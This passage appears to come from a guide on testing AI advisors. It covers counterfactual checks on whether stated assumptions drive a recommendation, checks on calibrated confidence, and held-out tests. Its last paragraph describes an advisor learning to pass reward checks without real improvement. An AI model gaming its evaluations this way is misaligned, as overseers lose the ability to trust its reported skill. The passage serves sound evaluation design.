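Testers can also check whether a stated assumption affects the advice by telling the advisor that the assumption is false and asking for a new recommendation. If the advisor has written that the reservoir depends on the farmers' land, news that a farmer has refused should change its advice. If the advice stays the same, either the assumption was never load-bearing or the advisor wasn't using it. In the reverse check, testers change something the advisor did not mention, such as the interest rate on the town's loan. If the recommendation changes, the advisor had left out something it depended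 on.

Testers can also check whether an advisor's stated confidence reflects the evidence by changing what is in the file. Its confidence should rise when they add a signed contract and fall when they remove ten years of river data. An advisor that attaches "moderate confidence" to everything may look modest, but it fails this test.

Once a developer uses these checks as rewards, an advisor can learn to pass them without getting better at surfacing load-bearing assumptions. The developer should therefore keep some of the plans and checks out of training, and people outside the company should write new ones from time to time. If an advisor scores much higher on the familiar tests than on the new ones, that would suggest the familiar tests overstate its skill.
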